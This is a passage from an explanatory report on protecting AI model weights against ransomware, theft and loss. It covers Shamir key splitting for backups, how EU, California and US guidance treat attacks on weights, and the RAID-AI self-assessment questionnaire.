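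Dividing the key reduces both risks. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. In the simplest case, any two people can recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point reveals nothing about the key because infinitely many lines pass through it. To require three people, the method uses a curve that three points determine. Real systems do these calculations with remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps the numbers within a fixed range.

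The table assumes a 5% chance that each person loses their piece and a 5% chance that a thief gets it, with no connection between one person's piece and another's:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 5% | 5% |
| Five people each hold the whole key | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five shares, all needed | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
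| Five shares, any three needed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all five people is the most likely way to lose the backups, even though it looks secure. Requiring any three of the five is sensible for most developers, and a small company could require any two of three. Thiergart and colleagues already recommend dividing control in this way for sensitive operations on weights, so a developer following their draft could extend the same system to backups.

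The low figures hold only if the shares are kept separately. A fire could destroy all five if they are in one office, and a single stolen login could expose them all if they are in the same password manager. The holders should also take part in restoration drills. Otherwise the company may discover only after an attack that one holder has left and two have forgotten their PINs.

Rebuilding the private key exposes it briefly on one machine. Some systems avoid this by having each holder do part of the decryption, so the whole key never exists in one place. These systems are more complicated, so a small company may do better with a method its staff can follow under pressure.

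### What laws and official guidance cover

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and California's law on frontier models both address model weights, but neither clearly requires developers to keep a restorable backup.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Theft of weights | Alteration | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, security commitment | Voluntary, supporting a binding law | Covered | Not named | Not named |
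| California, published safety framework | Binding | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| California, incident reports | Binding | Mainly if someone is hurt | Mainly if someone is hurt | Unclear |
| Anthropic's proposed definition | Not law | Covered | Covered if malicious | Unclear |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Voluntary | Covered for all data | Covered for all data | Covered for all data |

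The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Adequate cybersecurity could reasonably include protection against destruction, but the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, describes the security risks as unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

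The code's reporting rules are broader than its security commitment, which does not mention destruction. Developers have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and the rules mention cyberattacks as well as exfiltration. A ransomware attack that destroyed a covered model's weights would probably qualify.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". Encrypting a file modifies it, so this wording probably covers ransomware, but it less clearly covers an intruder who deletes the weights.

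The duty to report is much narrower. The first kind of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. A ransomware gang could therefore destroy a frontier developer's newest model without creating a duty to report under this part of the law.

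Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 counts intangible property, which could include weights. But a frontier model has to cause the damage, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Conventional ransomware that destroyed more than $1 billion worth of checkpoints would therefore not qualify, though an AI agent that did so might.

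When an incident qualifies, the developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot request individual reports, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Since few attacks on weights will meet the definition, the summaries are unlikely to show how common such attacks are.

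Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June, would drop the injury requirement for attacks on weights. It would cover any unauthorised exfiltration, and any modification that is unauthorised, deliberate and malicious. Encryption by ransomware fits the description of modification well. Whether deletion also counts as modification is less clear, and lawmakers could remove that doubt by adding the word "destruction".

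Some broader laws deal with loss more directly. The EU's data protection law treats the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data as a breach, and calls for organisations to be able to restore it after an incident. This would cover many training datasets. Most EU insurers must also maintain backup and recovery procedures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. If the insurance company in the earlier example were in the EU, it could therefore have a legal duty to back up its model, although no law on AI imposes one.

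US guidance is also broad but voluntary. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data, and recommends creating, protecting and testing backups. NIST's ransomware guidance, by Souppaya and colleagues, applies that framework to extortion. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency published with CISA and other agencies in April 2024, recommends isolating the storage that holds weights and using immutable backup storage, particularly for logs. A developer who followed both recommendations would have some protection against theft and loss.

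### RAID-AI

Most of the official guidance was not written for ransomware attacks on AI systems. The Ransomware Assessment and Incident Defense Framework for AI Systems (RAID-AI), a free tool released in October 2026, is meant to fill this gap. Poireault reports that Behnaz Karimi developed it over two years with help from Yuvaraj Govindarajulu. Both help lead a project on listing the components of AI systems at OWASP, a software security non-profit.

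RAID-AI is an online questionnaire in which a security team rates the maturity of each control on a list from zero to five. Some controls are general, such as recovery, staff training and the protection of sensitive data. Others concern AI, including data, tools and the environment in which a model runs. The website turns the scores into charts and a report of the main weaknesses.

The tool links its controls to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0, so a company that already uses either can reuse some of its work. Users can also match possible attacks to three public catalogues of attack methods, two from the research organisation MITRE and one from NIST.

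RAID-AI doesn't connect to the company's systems or ask for its documents. This makes it safe to try, but nobody independently checks the answers. A team could give itself four out of five for recovery without ever restoring a model. Karimi recommends that managers, engineers and AI security specialists fill it in together, which might expose some overly optimistic answers. They could also require evidence for each score, the most useful for recovery being the record of the last full restoration drill.
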